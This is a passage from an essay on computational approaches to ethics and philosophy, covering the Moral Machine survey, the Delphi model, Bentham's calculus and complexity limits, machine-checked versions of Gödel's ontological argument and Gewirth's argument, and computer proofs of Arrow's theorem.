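This doesn't conflict with Hume's law. "The glass contains H₂O" doesn't entail "the glass contains water" by logic alone, because we also need the premise that water is H₂O. The computer would likewise need the premise that goodness is pleasure. Pigden makes a similar point about the view that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones. A statement linking the two may be true, even necessarily true, without being a truth of logic. If naturalism is true, though, someone could perhaps discover the normative premise, as chemists discovered what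 water is.

Other philosophers think moral truths are facts about what people would endorse under ideal conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts, making no mistakes in reasoning and having nothing to gain. A computer would then have to predict what people would endorse under those conditions. Suppose 60 percent of a group approve of a risky drug trial at first, 45 percent after reading about the risks and 40 percent after talking to patients. A program might use many such studies to estimate how many people would approve if they knew everything relevant.

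Nobody could check that estimate directly, because nobody has ever known everything relevant. Someone also has to say which conditions are ideal. Should the judges be calm, or does anger help people notice injustice? If "ideal" means "such that people judge well", the definition contains a normative premise. If it refers to a list of psychological conditions, the prediction is purely factual, but we can still ask why the verdicts of people in those conditions should bind anyone else. And if people would still disagree under ideal conditions, this view doesn't give a single answer.

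G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is not identical to any natural property. Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly wonder whether it is good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor can't sensibly wonder whether he is married. Moore thought that the question about goodness would stay open whatever natural property we put in place of pleasure. One can ask the same question about ideal endorsement, by asking whether something that everyone would approve of under ideal conditions is right.

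The standard answer to Moore is that an open question shows only that two expressions differ in meaning, and they can still refer to the same thing. Before people knew any chemistry, they could sensibly have wondered whether water was H₂O, even though it is. I think this answer succeeds against Moore's general conclusion, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that goodness is pleasure or any other natural property. Chemists could test what water is made of by breaking it down into hydrogen and oxygen and recombining them, but naturalists have to argue from how well an identity fits our moral judgments, which a computer would have to get from people.

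### The Moral Machine

If what is right depends on what people would endorse, one might begin with what they endorse now. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected these opinions on a huge scale. From June 2016, its website showed visitors a self-driving car that was about to kill someone. In one example, the brakes have failed, and the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

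Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. A program drew 12 of them from about 26 million possibilities, which let the researchers separate the effects of nine factors, including the number, age and sex of the people at risk and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Some weaker preferences are more troubling. For instance, visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* ranks the preference for high social status fifth of the nine.

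The researchers then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Includes | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Falls between the other two on sparing the young |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France, some territories once under French rule | Stronger preference for the young, people of high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

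People in individualistic cultures also tended to show a stronger preference for saving the greater number.

The experiment recorded the choices that people who chose to visit a website made in imaginary cases where they knew for certain who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not match each country's population, and they say that policymakers needn't follow public opinion. They found a strong preference for saving children, but they point out that an official German ethics commission had ruled out distinctions based on age in 2017.

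Even if a perfect survey showed that most people want a car to spare the executive, it wouldn't follow that the car ought to do so. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that cars ought to do what most people prefer, and the case of the executive is a good reason to reject that premise.

A relativist might reply that whatever a society mostly believes to be right is right for that society. According to *The Relativistic Car*, if two cultures disagree about an action, the relativist holds that it is right for members of one and wrong for members of the other, while the universalist holds that it is right for both or wrong for both. Since the experiment put Spain in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, a relativist might have to say that the right way to program a car differs between the two countries, at least in cases where the different weights change the answer.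 If relativism were true, survey results could establish what is right for each society, but no survey result supports relativism itself, because a universalist can accept every figure and still say that some countries are mistaken.

The data are still useful to someone who already has a suitable normative premise. If rules for cars ought to be ones the public can live with, then what the public will tolerate matters a lot.

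### Delphi

The Moral Machine could only record answers to the dilemmas its designers had built. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on situations people described in their own words. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, made by crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. The judgments came from existing datasets on social norms, moral judgments, short moral stories and social biases.

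Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports how often Delphi agreed with people. Delphi could also take some context into account. It judged that ignoring a phone call from one's boss was bad, and still bad during workdays, but justifiable if one was in a meeting.

Delphi's developers reported that it also had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors easily got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

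The 90 percent figure measures agreement with people's judgments, so a model that matched them perfectly would still be wrong whenever those judgments were wrong. The figure also doesn't show what to do in cases where people bend the rules. Discover gives the example of stealing money to feed one's hungry children, which people might excuse, and asks how a moral machine should respond. More data about what people excuse wouldn't answer that question.

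Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes people's moral views without endorsing them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that issues moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This seems right to me as a criticism of how Delphi presented its answers. It gave verdicts such as "It's rude" instead of factual claims such as "Most crowdworkers would call this rude," which we could test by asking them. Rewording the verdicts as factual claims would have made the output more honest, though many users would probably still have treated a majority opinion as advice.

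Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later gave a new account of the project in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They start by noting that millions of people already use chatbots and other AI systems to help make decisions. That is a good reason to find out which moral views a machine's answers reflect, whether or not those views are correct.

### Calculating with an agreed theory

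Suppose everyone agreed on a normative premise, such as the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1789 proposal that we judge actions by the balance of pleasure over pain they produce. He listed what to take into account: how intense a pleasure or pain is, how long it lasts, how certain and how near it is, what further pleasures or pains it tends to bring, and how many people it affects.

The example below shows one way to turn part of that list into arithmetic. A town council can pay for either an open-air concert, which has a 20 percent chance of being rained off, or a week of heating for the swimming pool. The figures are invented. Intensity is negative for pains, and each total is the product of the four numbers before it.

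| Effect | People | Hours each | Intensity | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert: audience | 200 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1,920 |
| Concert: neighbours disturbed | 60 | 3 | −2 | 0.8 | −288 |
| Pool: swimmers | 50 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1,750 |

The concert scores 1,632 and the pool 1,750, so the council should heat the pool. But if the audience's enjoyment is 4.5 instead of 4, the concert scores 1,872, which is more than the pool. Nobody has an instrument that can tell 4 from 4.5 or show that a swimmer's 5 equals a listener's 5. So even with a fully precise theory, the council may not know which option scores higher.

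### When there are too many plans

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) sets aside the problem of measurement by imagining an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any possible action. Choosing the best single action is then easy, since with 60 options you consult the oracle 60 times.

People usually do more than one thing, however, and the value of doing two things together may not be the sum of their separate values. Stenseke compares this to a salad bar, where someone who loves both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may find them disgusting together. A concert next to the pool might likewise spoil the swimming. If actions can interact in any way at all, the only sure way to find the best plan is to ask the oracle about every combination. If the order of the actions matters as well, there are far more plans to ask about:

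| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |
| 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | about 2 followed by 82 zeros |

At a billion questions per second, going through the combinations of 60 actions would take about 37 years. With only 20 actions whose order matters, it would take about 210 years.

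Without the oracle, the machine also has to predict the consequences of each plan. Stenseke collects results showing that exact reasoning about probabilities is intractable in general, and that planning over an unlimited future with incomplete information can't be computed even in principle. Rule-based theories face similar limits. For example, no program can determine, for every set of rules written in a standard logical language, whether the rules are consistent. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

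I think that's right if "perfect" means exactly correct in every case, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Most of these results concern the worst cases, and many depend on the unproved belief that P and NP are different. Stenseke himself notes that a person with four possible actions has at most 64 plans to compare.

The results don't refute the theories either. A utilitarian can say that her theory correctly defines the best plan even if nobody can find it, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody can calculate. Stenseke replies that a theory meant to guide action should require agents to solve only problems they have the resources to solve. Bentham's theory could fail that test and still be true, but a council would then need a simpler way to make decisions.

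### What approximation rescues

One such procedure is an approximation algorithm, which may miss the best answer but is guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of it. Suppose the council has £100,000 to divide among 300 possible projects, each of which fits the budget on its own, and that their benefits add up. It can take projects in order of benefit per pound until the next one doesn't fit, then compare that set with the single most beneficial project and choose whichever is better. A computer can do this almost instantly, and the choice always provides at least half the benefit of the best possible plan.

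We can check the result by hand with three projects. Project A costs £60,000 and has a benefit of 90, B costs £50,000 and has a benefit of 70, and C costs £50,000 and has a benefit of 65. A gives the most benefit per pound, so the council takes it first, and then neither of the others fits within the remaining budget. The best plan is B and C together, with a benefit of 135. The council gets 90, two thirds of that.

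The guarantee depends on the total benefit being the sum of the projects' individual benefits. If projects can affect each other's benefits, an unexamined combination could be far better than all the others, and no shortcut can rule this out. For some of the probability problems that Stenseke surveys, even finding a good approximation is intractable.

Even when a plan is guaranteed to be at least half as good as the best one, someone has to decide whether that is good enough, because the proof doesn't justify accepting less than the best. Half the possible benefit may be acceptable for summer entertainment. But if the council were choosing between rescue plans and the best one would save 100 people, a plan half as good would let 50 of them die. A theory that requires the best possible outcome rules this out, and a theory that requires only a good enough outcome needs a standard for what is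 good enough. Stenseke observes that the acceptable distance from the best outcome may vary greatly from case to case and needs its own justification.

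## Checking philosophical arguments by machine proof

Once people have supplied the premises of an argument, a computer can often check what follows from them. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that there is no possible case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish can fly, and trout are fish, so trout can fly" is valid but unsound. A computer can confirm that it is valid, but we have to know that some fish can't fly to tell that it is unsound.

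Under this definition of validity, every conclusion follows from premises that contradict each other, including the opposite of the intended one. Such premises can never all be true, so there is no case in which they are all true and the conclusion is false. A valid argument with inconsistent premises therefore gives no support to its conclusion, and people can easily miss an inconsistency in a long list of premises.

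### From ordinary words to a machine's verdict

The first step is formalisation, which means translating the argument into a logical language that a machine can process. One argument to formalise is that every event has a cause, so there is a cause of every event. The premise means that for every event there is something that caused it. The conclusion could mean the same, but someone who wants to prove that there was a first cause needs it to mean that one thing caused every event. The two meanings have different formulas in logical notation, so whoever formalises the argument has to choose between them.

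If she chooses the second, a model finder can refute the argument much as a solver would refute the one about compulsory voting. A model finder is a program that looks for small cases that meet given conditions. Here it could find a case with just two events, in which a match caused a spark, a stone caused a splash, and nothing caused both. The premise is then true and the conclusion false. Logicians call such a case a countermodel.

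A theorem prover searches for a proof, typically by assuming the premises and the denial of the conclusion and trying to derive a contradiction. Many philosophers and computer scientists run both theorem provers and model finders from within Isabelle, a proof assistant. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) demonstrates the process. The user states a claim, and Isabelle passes it to several outside provers. If one reports a proof, Isabelle tries to rebuild it by its own trusted methods. If this fails, the user has good evidence that a proof exists but no verified proof. Meanwhile, a model finder called Nitpick looks for countermodels. Sometimes neither search finds anything, which leaves the question open because there may be a longer proof or a larger countermodel.

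Isabelle uses higher-order logic, which can express claims about properties of properties, such as "honesty is a good quality". But it has no words for "necessarily" and "possibly", which many philosophical arguments need. The logic of those words is called modal logic, and Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson found a way to embed it in higher-order logic:

- Instead of treating a sentence as simply true or false, they treat it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If there are two worlds and it rains only in the first, "it rains" becomes the set containing the first world.
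- "Necessarily, it rains" is true in a world if it rains in every world accessible from that one, meaning every world that counts as possible from its point of view. "Possibly, it rains" is true if it rains in at least one of them.
- If both worlds are accessible from both, "possibly, it rains" becomes the set of both worlds and "necessarily, it rains" becomes the empty set.

Higher-order logic can already describe sets, so the ordinary tools can now reason about necessity. The user also chooses which worlds are accessible from each world, meaning possible from its standpoint. The weakest standard system, K, makes no assumption about this. The system KB assumes that if world 2 is accessible from world 1, then world 1 is accessible from world 2. S5, a stronger system that philosophers often use for necessity, also assumes that every world is accessible from itself, and that if world 2 is accessible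 from world 1 and world 3 from world 2, then world 3 is accessible from world 1.

### Gödel's axioms

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades. In spring 1970 he showed Dana Scott a sketch of it and asked him to keep it confidential. Scott mentioned a slightly modified version in a seminar soon afterwards, and that version spread, which he says still embarrasses him. A fuller manuscript dated 1970 was found among Gödel's papers after his death.

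Gödel takes the notion of a positive property as basic and doesn't define it. In his axioms, one property necessarily implies another if, in every possible world, whatever has the first also has the second. The table below gives the manuscript's axioms in words. The names in its first column are only labels.

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| Combination | Any combination of positive properties is positive |
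| Division | For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both |
| Stability | A positive property is necessarily positive |
| Existence | Necessary existence is positive |
| Inheritance | Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive |

The argument also uses three definitions. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. An essence of a thing is a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

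### The contradiction Leo-II found

Philosophers discussed Gödel's argument for some forty years without reporting that these axioms contradict each other. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, the theorem prover Leo-II detected this automatically in 2013. Its output was so hard to read that they needed a good deal of time to understand it, and they had to reconstruct the proof in Isabelle. The contradiction arises like this:

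1. Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so in no world is there a thing that has it but lacks some other property. By the definition above, it necessarily implies every property.
2. An essence of Ada is any property that necessarily implies all of Ada's properties. Being different from oneself does that, so it is an essence of Ada, and likewise of everything else.
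3. Ada has necessary existence only if there is necessarily something with each of her essences. But nothing can be different from itself. So neither Ada nor anything else can have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is therefore another property that nothing can have, and it too necessarily implies every property.
5. By the existence axiom, necessary existence is positive. By inheritance, every property is then positive, including being tall and not being tall. The division axiom rules this out.

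The machine-checked version in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1* derives the contradiction from only the three axioms in step 5 and the definitions of essence and necessary existence. It doesn't use the definition of God, and it works even in the modal logic K. Because Gödel's 1970 axioms are inconsistent, they prove both that God exists and that God doesn't.

Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, note that Leo-II found the crucial property, "different from oneself", by blind guessing. It put this property into a general claim about properties, though nothing in the problem suggested it. A person might well have dismissed such a property as too silly to try. The philosopher R. M. Adams had come close in 1995, when he observed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything and that this had undesirable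 consequences.

In the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* (2022), Timothy Chow called the flaw "a minor, fixable bug", while Benzmüller said that he knew of no earlier report of it. Chow has a point, because Scott had already removed the flaw without knowing it was there, by adding a clause he found natural, that a thing must actually have its essence. Nothing is different from itself, so with this clause being different from itself is no longer an essence of anything, and the derivation stops at step 2. Gödel had included the same clause in earlier notes, and nobody knows whether he left it out in 1970 on purpose.

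Provers have also caught mistakes in published philosophy. Daniel Kirchner and colleagues report that Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left as an exercise for readers. A more serious case concerned Zalta's own theory of abstract objects. In this theory, an abstract object "encodes" the properties that characterise it, but it need not have them. Sherlock Holmes, for instance, encodes being a detective but isn't one. The property of encoding some property that one lacks leads to a contradiction, because an object that encoded only this property would have it if and only if it lacked it. Zalta had banned expressions for such properties, but Kirchner's work in Isabelle showed that they could be reintroduced through phrases of the form "the thing that...". Zalta still holds the theory, but he has changed it to permit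 the expressions without assuming that each of them stands for a property.

### What the repaired argument proves

With Scott's clause added, Nitpick finds a case in which all the axioms hold. It has one world and one being, which is God-like. The axioms are therefore consistent. Scott also replaced the combination axiom with the simpler assumption that being God-like is itself a positive property. In his version the proof runs as follows:

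1. It is possible for something to have any given positive property. If nothing could have it, it would necessarily imply every property, and both being tall and not being tall would be positive.
2. Being God-like is positive, so it is possible that there is a God-like being.
3. A God-like being has only positive properties, because if it had one that wasn't positive, the negation of that property would be positive and it would have that as well. By stability, each of its properties is necessarily positive, so any God-like being in any accessible world has them all. Being God-like is therefore an essence of a God-like being.
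4. Necessary existence is positive, so a God-like being has it. If there is a God-like being in one world, there is one in every world accessible from it.
5. By step 2, some world accessible from ours contains a God-like being. If accessibility runs both ways, our world is accessible from that one and therefore contains a God-like being too. The same reasoning applies to every other world.

The provers verified each step and identified what it depends on. Only step 5 needs an assumption about accessibility, which is that it runs both ways. KB is therefore enough, though philosophers had argued about whether the proof depends on the whole of S5. Without any assumption about accessibility the argument fails, since Nitpick found a two-world countermodel. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject an axiom, a definition, or the assumption that accessibility runs both ways.

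In 2025, Benzmüller and Scott returned to Gödel's 1970 manuscript, kept as close to its wording as they could, and found that the proof depends on a footnote. Gödel's combination axiom is about two properties, and the footnote adds "and for any number of summands". The provers could establish that a God-like being is possible when the footnote was added as an axiom, but not with pairs alone, because a God-like being combines all positive properties at once, and there may be infinitely many.

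Benzmüller and Scott found a second way to remove the contradiction: keep Gödel's definition of essence, but stipulate that an empty property doesn't necessarily imply anything. Nitpick confirmed that this is consistent. Several external theorem provers reported a proof that a God-like being is possible under this stipulation, but Isabelle couldn't reconstruct it, so Benzmüller and Scott marked it as unverified.

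### Every truth becomes necessary

The repaired axioms imply that every truth is necessary, so nothing could have happened otherwise. Logicians call this modal collapse, and many philosophers find it unacceptable. Suppose it rained in Vienna this morning. The God-like being then has the property of being such that it rained in Vienna this morning. Since being God-like is its essence, every God-like being in every accessible world has that property too. Each of those worlds contains a God-like being, so it rained in Vienna this morning in all of them, and the rain was necessary. The same argument works for any other truth. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out the collapse before computers confirmed it. It comes from Gödel's axioms rather than from the embedding, because Nitpick finds worlds that differ from one another once those axioms are removed.

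Kirchner and colleagues compare two attempts to avoid the collapse, both of which the provers showed to be valid. C. Anthony Anderson weakened the division axiom so that a property and its negation may both fail to be positive, and changed the definitions of "God-like" and "essence" to match. As a result, there could be several God-like beings, differing only in properties that are neutral in this way. Melvin Fitting applied "positive" only to properties that the same things have in every world. This departs from the word's normal meaning, since if honesty were positive in Fitting's sense, no honest person could have been dishonest.

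Others see no need to avoid modal collapse. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, use Gödel's notes and conversations to argue that he wanted the collapse, as part of a view of the world as a single rational whole. A prover can't help determine what Gödel thought.

It did help with a related dispute in 2026. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and a co-author, Gomes, had claimed that collapse is built into any argument that gives positive properties a certain structure, roughly division, inheritance and combination, with a God-like being whose properties are exactly the positive ones. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answered with a countermodel small enough to check by hand. It has two worlds, each accessible from both, and one being, which exists in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly the ones this being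 has there. Both worlds therefore have the required structure, and the being is God-like in each. If it rains only in the second world, being such that it rains is positive there but not in the first, and the rain isn't necessary.

The axiom that fails in this case is stability, the principle that positive properties are necessarily positive. Benzmüller proves that, given the rest of the structure, stability holds if and only if every truth is necessary. A philosopher who likes the structure and wants some things to be contingent now knows to give up stability. The remaining dispute is whether stability should count as part of the structure, which is partly about how to use a word.

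### When a premise turns out to be idle

Provers can also show that an argument doesn't need all its premises. The best-known example concerns Anselm of Canterbury, who argued in the eleventh century that God, the being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one, must exist. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta reconstructed his argument with three premises. According to Kirchner and colleagues, they then used the theorem prover Prover9 and found that one of the three was enough.

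The remaining premise is that if the greatest conceivable being doesn't exist, then one can conceive of something greater than it. The two-line proof assumes that the greatest conceivable being doesn't exist. By the premise, one can then conceive of something greater than the greatest conceivable being. This is a contradiction, so the greatest conceivable being exists.

A shorter argument isn't necessarily more persuasive. One of the premises that became unnecessary said that there is a greatest conceivable being, at least as an object of thought. A sceptic might deny this, as she might deny that there is a greatest conceivable number. If "the greatest conceivable being" picks out nothing, then nothing is greater than the thing it picks out, and the surviving premise is false. She can therefore reject both premises for the same reason. The simplification combines two disputed claims in one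 sentence, though it does make clear where the dispute lies.

Benzmüller also used his programs to reduce Gödel's argument to three axioms, which he sets out in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022): the empty property isn't positive, whatever a positive property implies is positive, and being God-like is positive. Here one property "implies" another if everything that in fact has the first also has the second. Even in the modal logic K, it follows that a God-like being exists. A property that nothing has implies the empty property in this weak sense, so it can't be positive. Every positive property therefore belongs to something, and since being God-like is positive, something is God-like.

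But then the first two axioms allow us to call a property positive only if something actually has it, so someone who doubts that there is a God-like being has just as much reason to doubt the third axiom. Benzmüller himself wondered whether the argument had become too simple, in a November 2022 message in the same mailing-list thread. In his longer argument, Gödel at least tries to derive existence from possibility.

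### Is it still the philosopher's argument?

A verified proof establishes something about the formulas that somebody typed in, but not that they express the original argument. Gödel's term "necessary existence", for example, means much more than existing in every possible world, as Koons points out in *Sobel on Gödel's Ontological Proof*. Suppose the number 7 exists in every world and is Ada's favourite number, though she might have had no favourite. An essence of 7 has to imply all its properties, including being Ada's favourite. In a world where Ada has no favourite number, nothing has such an essence, so 7 lacks necessary existence in Gödel's sense although it exists in every world. Only a thing with no accidental properties could have necessary existence in this sense. A reader who accepts the existence axiom because existing necessarily sounds like a perfection has accepted more than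 she realised, which makes it less surprising that everything turns out to be necessary in Gödel's system.

"Positive" is a harder case, because the computer has only the axioms to work from. Benzmüller and Scott rewrote the axioms with negative properties in place of positive ones and proved that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists. This being had the same properties as the God-like being of the original proof. The axioms describe a pattern but don't require the properties that fit it to be good.

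The embedding can introduce errors by letting the machine prove things that the original theory doesn't support. The website of a Stanford project calls these "artifactual theorems" (*Computational Metaphysics*). For standard modal logic the risk is small, because logicians have proved that reasoning about possible worlds gives the same results as reasoning from the usual axioms. Nobody has proved this for Zalta's theory, so Kirchner added a layer to his implementation that allows only the theory's own axioms and rules.

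### A moral principle from logic alone?

The most ambitious ethical argument that anyone has put through these tools is Alan Gewirth's. Gewirth, an American philosopher, claimed that anyone who acts at all must accept a basic moral principle or contradict herself. The principle is that one should respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as one's own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised the argument in Isabelle. Its main steps, as any agent might go through them, are these:

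1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

To express this, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined several existing systems into a logic with obligations that hold under given conditions, necessity, and the word "I". The word "I" matters because Gewirth claimed that every agent has to accept his steps from her own point of view, not that they are true in every possible world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller represent this using the philosopher David Kaplan's idea that a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. They chose this reading because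 it seemed to capture what Gewirth meant by "dialectically necessary", but another interpreter might choose differently.

The researchers who reconstructed Gewirth's argument report that their version is valid after some small repairs. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), theorem provers helped them find these repairs. They say they don't mean to defend Gewirth against rival theories.

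Most readers will be suspicious of the move from step 4 to step 5. If the first four steps only describe what an agent wants and needs, then by Hume's law a formal version can be valid only if an axiom or definition connects needs with rights. Alternatively, "good" in step 2 might already mean that other people ought not to interfere. But then someone who wants things but makes no claim on anyone can act without accepting step 2.

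Gewirth's defenders would say that freedom and well-being are special because an agent needs them for every purpose she could have. But Ben also needs a kidney for every purpose he could have, and that left open whether he had a right to the only one available. The move from step 5 to step 6 can also be disputed. Perhaps consistency requires Ada to admit that Ben has as much reason to claim a right as she has, but it is less clear that she must therefore respect his claim, since she might see the two of them as competitors.

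*Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes to make advanced AI systems safe by using Gewirth's argument for a moral principle that, according to the paper, would bind any agent capable of reasoning. The paper acknowledges that much of this is still a research plan. The machine-checked proof gives the plan only limited support, because it shows that an agent who accepts the axioms and rejects the principle contradicts itself, but an agent can avoid that contradiction by rejecting one of the axioms.

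*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalises Immanuel Kant's ethics by adding about 100 lines of code to a logic of obligation in Isabelle. Kant held that one may act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that one could will everyone to follow. The project used Nitpick to show that this principle doesn't follow from the logic of obligation alone. It therefore adds the principle as an axiom, and Nitpick found a model in which the axiom and the logic both hold. The project then applies the program to lies and jokes, and reproduces the Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard's solution to a dilemma that philosophers had debated for decades. This doesn't prove Kant's principle, which is an explicit premise that readers can reject.

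### Language models as translators

These projects are rare partly because they take so much skill. Benzmüller wrote in 2022 that the work still needed a logician who knows the tools as well as a philosopher or theologian who knows the argument, and he hoped the logician would gradually become less necessary. Benzmüller and Scott say that Isabelle has a steep learning curve. A language model that could turn a philosopher's prose into formulas would remove much of that obstacle.

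Benzmüller's 2026 reply to Odifreddi and Gomes is an early example. He states that Anthropic's language model Claude supported the preparation of the paper, especially the machine-checked part, and that he reviewed and verified all of it himself. He also records which results Isabelle has proved and which rest only on a model finder's output. Nitpick generated the initial version of the two-world countermodel. He then wrote it out and had Isabelle check a proof that it does what he says, so readers don't need to trust Claude or Nitpick about that result. But the case is weak evidence of how often language models mistranslate arguments, since Benzmüller has been formalising this one for more than a decade and would be unusually quick to notice a bad translation.

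A proof assistant won't detect a mistranslation. If a language model translated "every event has a cause" as "there is one thing that caused every event", Isabelle would certify that a first cause follows, because it does follow from that formula. Mathematicians already have this problem, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version showed, but they usually agree about what a theorem is supposed to mean. Two careful readers of Gewirth may disagree about what he meant by "good", and then no single translation will satisfy both. They could ask for two translations and compare what follows from each. If the right to freedom follows from one and Nitpick finds a countermodel to the other, they will at least know that the argument's validity depends on which meaning of "good" is used.

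## Testing political ideals by exhaustive search and simulation

Gewirth's readers disagree about what he meant by "good", but some political ideals are easier to put into a formula because they concern procedures. A voting rule takes in ballots and returns a result. With few voters and few options, a computer can list every possible set of ballots, and an ideal such as "no one person should rule" can be written as a condition on the rule's results across that list. The computer can then search for a rule that meets several such conditions.

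### Condorcet's cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described a problem with the ideal that the majority should decide. Suppose three councillors rank three projects that their town could fund:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | clinic | school | road |
| Ben | school | road | clinic |
| Cleo | road | clinic | school |

Ada and Cleo prefer the clinic to the school, Ada and Ben prefer the school to the road, and Ben and Cleo prefer the road to the clinic. So whichever project the council funds, a majority of two to one would rather have funded another one.

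The council could vote on two projects first and then put the winner against the third. The third project wins whichever two the council starts with. If it starts with the clinic and the school, for example, the road wins. So whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the project.

Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and majority voting produces a cycle (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) in only 12 of them. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) represents each ranking as three binary digits, one for each pair of options. Of the eight possible sequences, six are rankings and two are cycles. Each person's ranking is one of the six, but majority voting decides each pair separately, so it can produce a cycle.

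### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every other rule has some defect too. He considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the whole society, and he set four conditions:

- **Any ballots:** the rule returns a ranking for every combination of rankings the voters might have.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks one option above another, so does society.
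- **Independence:** how society ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose ranking society adopts in every combination.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options. It is easy to meet any three of them:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Decide each pair by majority | Any ballots, because of cycles |
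| Return the same ranking whatever the ballots | Unanimity |
| Give points for each place and add them up | Independence |
| Adopt Ada's ranking | No dictator |

The points rule fails in the least obvious way. Suppose five people rank three projects, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Three of them rank the projects clinic, school, road, and the other two rank them school, road, clinic. The school beats the clinic by 7 points to 6. If those two voters then move the road from second place to last, the clinic beats the school by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the clinic is better than the school.

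People want independence because they don't want a hopeless candidate to decide the contest between two serious ones. But a defender of the points rule can reply that the road's position is relevant. A voter who puts the clinic below even the road may dislike it more strongly, and perhaps a fair rule should take that into account.

The condition about dictators is weaker than the ideal behind it. A rule that adopted Ada's ranking in every combination but one would satisfy the condition, but few democrats would be happy with that rule. This makes the theorem more worrying, because even such a weak condition can't be satisfied together with the others.

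### How a computer can rule out 10²⁸ voting rules

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, proved Arrow's theorem by having a computer handle the smallest interesting case, which has two voters and three options without ties. Each voter can rank the options in six ways, so there are 36 combinations. A rule assigns one of the six rankings to each combination, so there are 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) possible rules. Testing them one at a time, at a billion per second, would take more than 300 billion years.

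The conditions eliminate most of the rules in bulk. Independence means a rule must treat each pair of options separately, and each pair has four cases, depending on which voter prefers which option. Unanimity settles the two cases in which the voters agree. That leaves two open cases for each of the three pairs, or six yes-or-no choices, which makes 64 candidate rules. Of these, 62 produce a cycle for some combination of ballots. The other two are dictatorships, one by each voter.

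Tang and Lin got this result in two ways. One program built rules one combination at a time, dropping any partial rule that broke unanimity or independence. It found exactly two complete rules, both dictatorships. They also gave all the conditions to a SAT solver, which found that no rule meets them all. Each method took less than a second.

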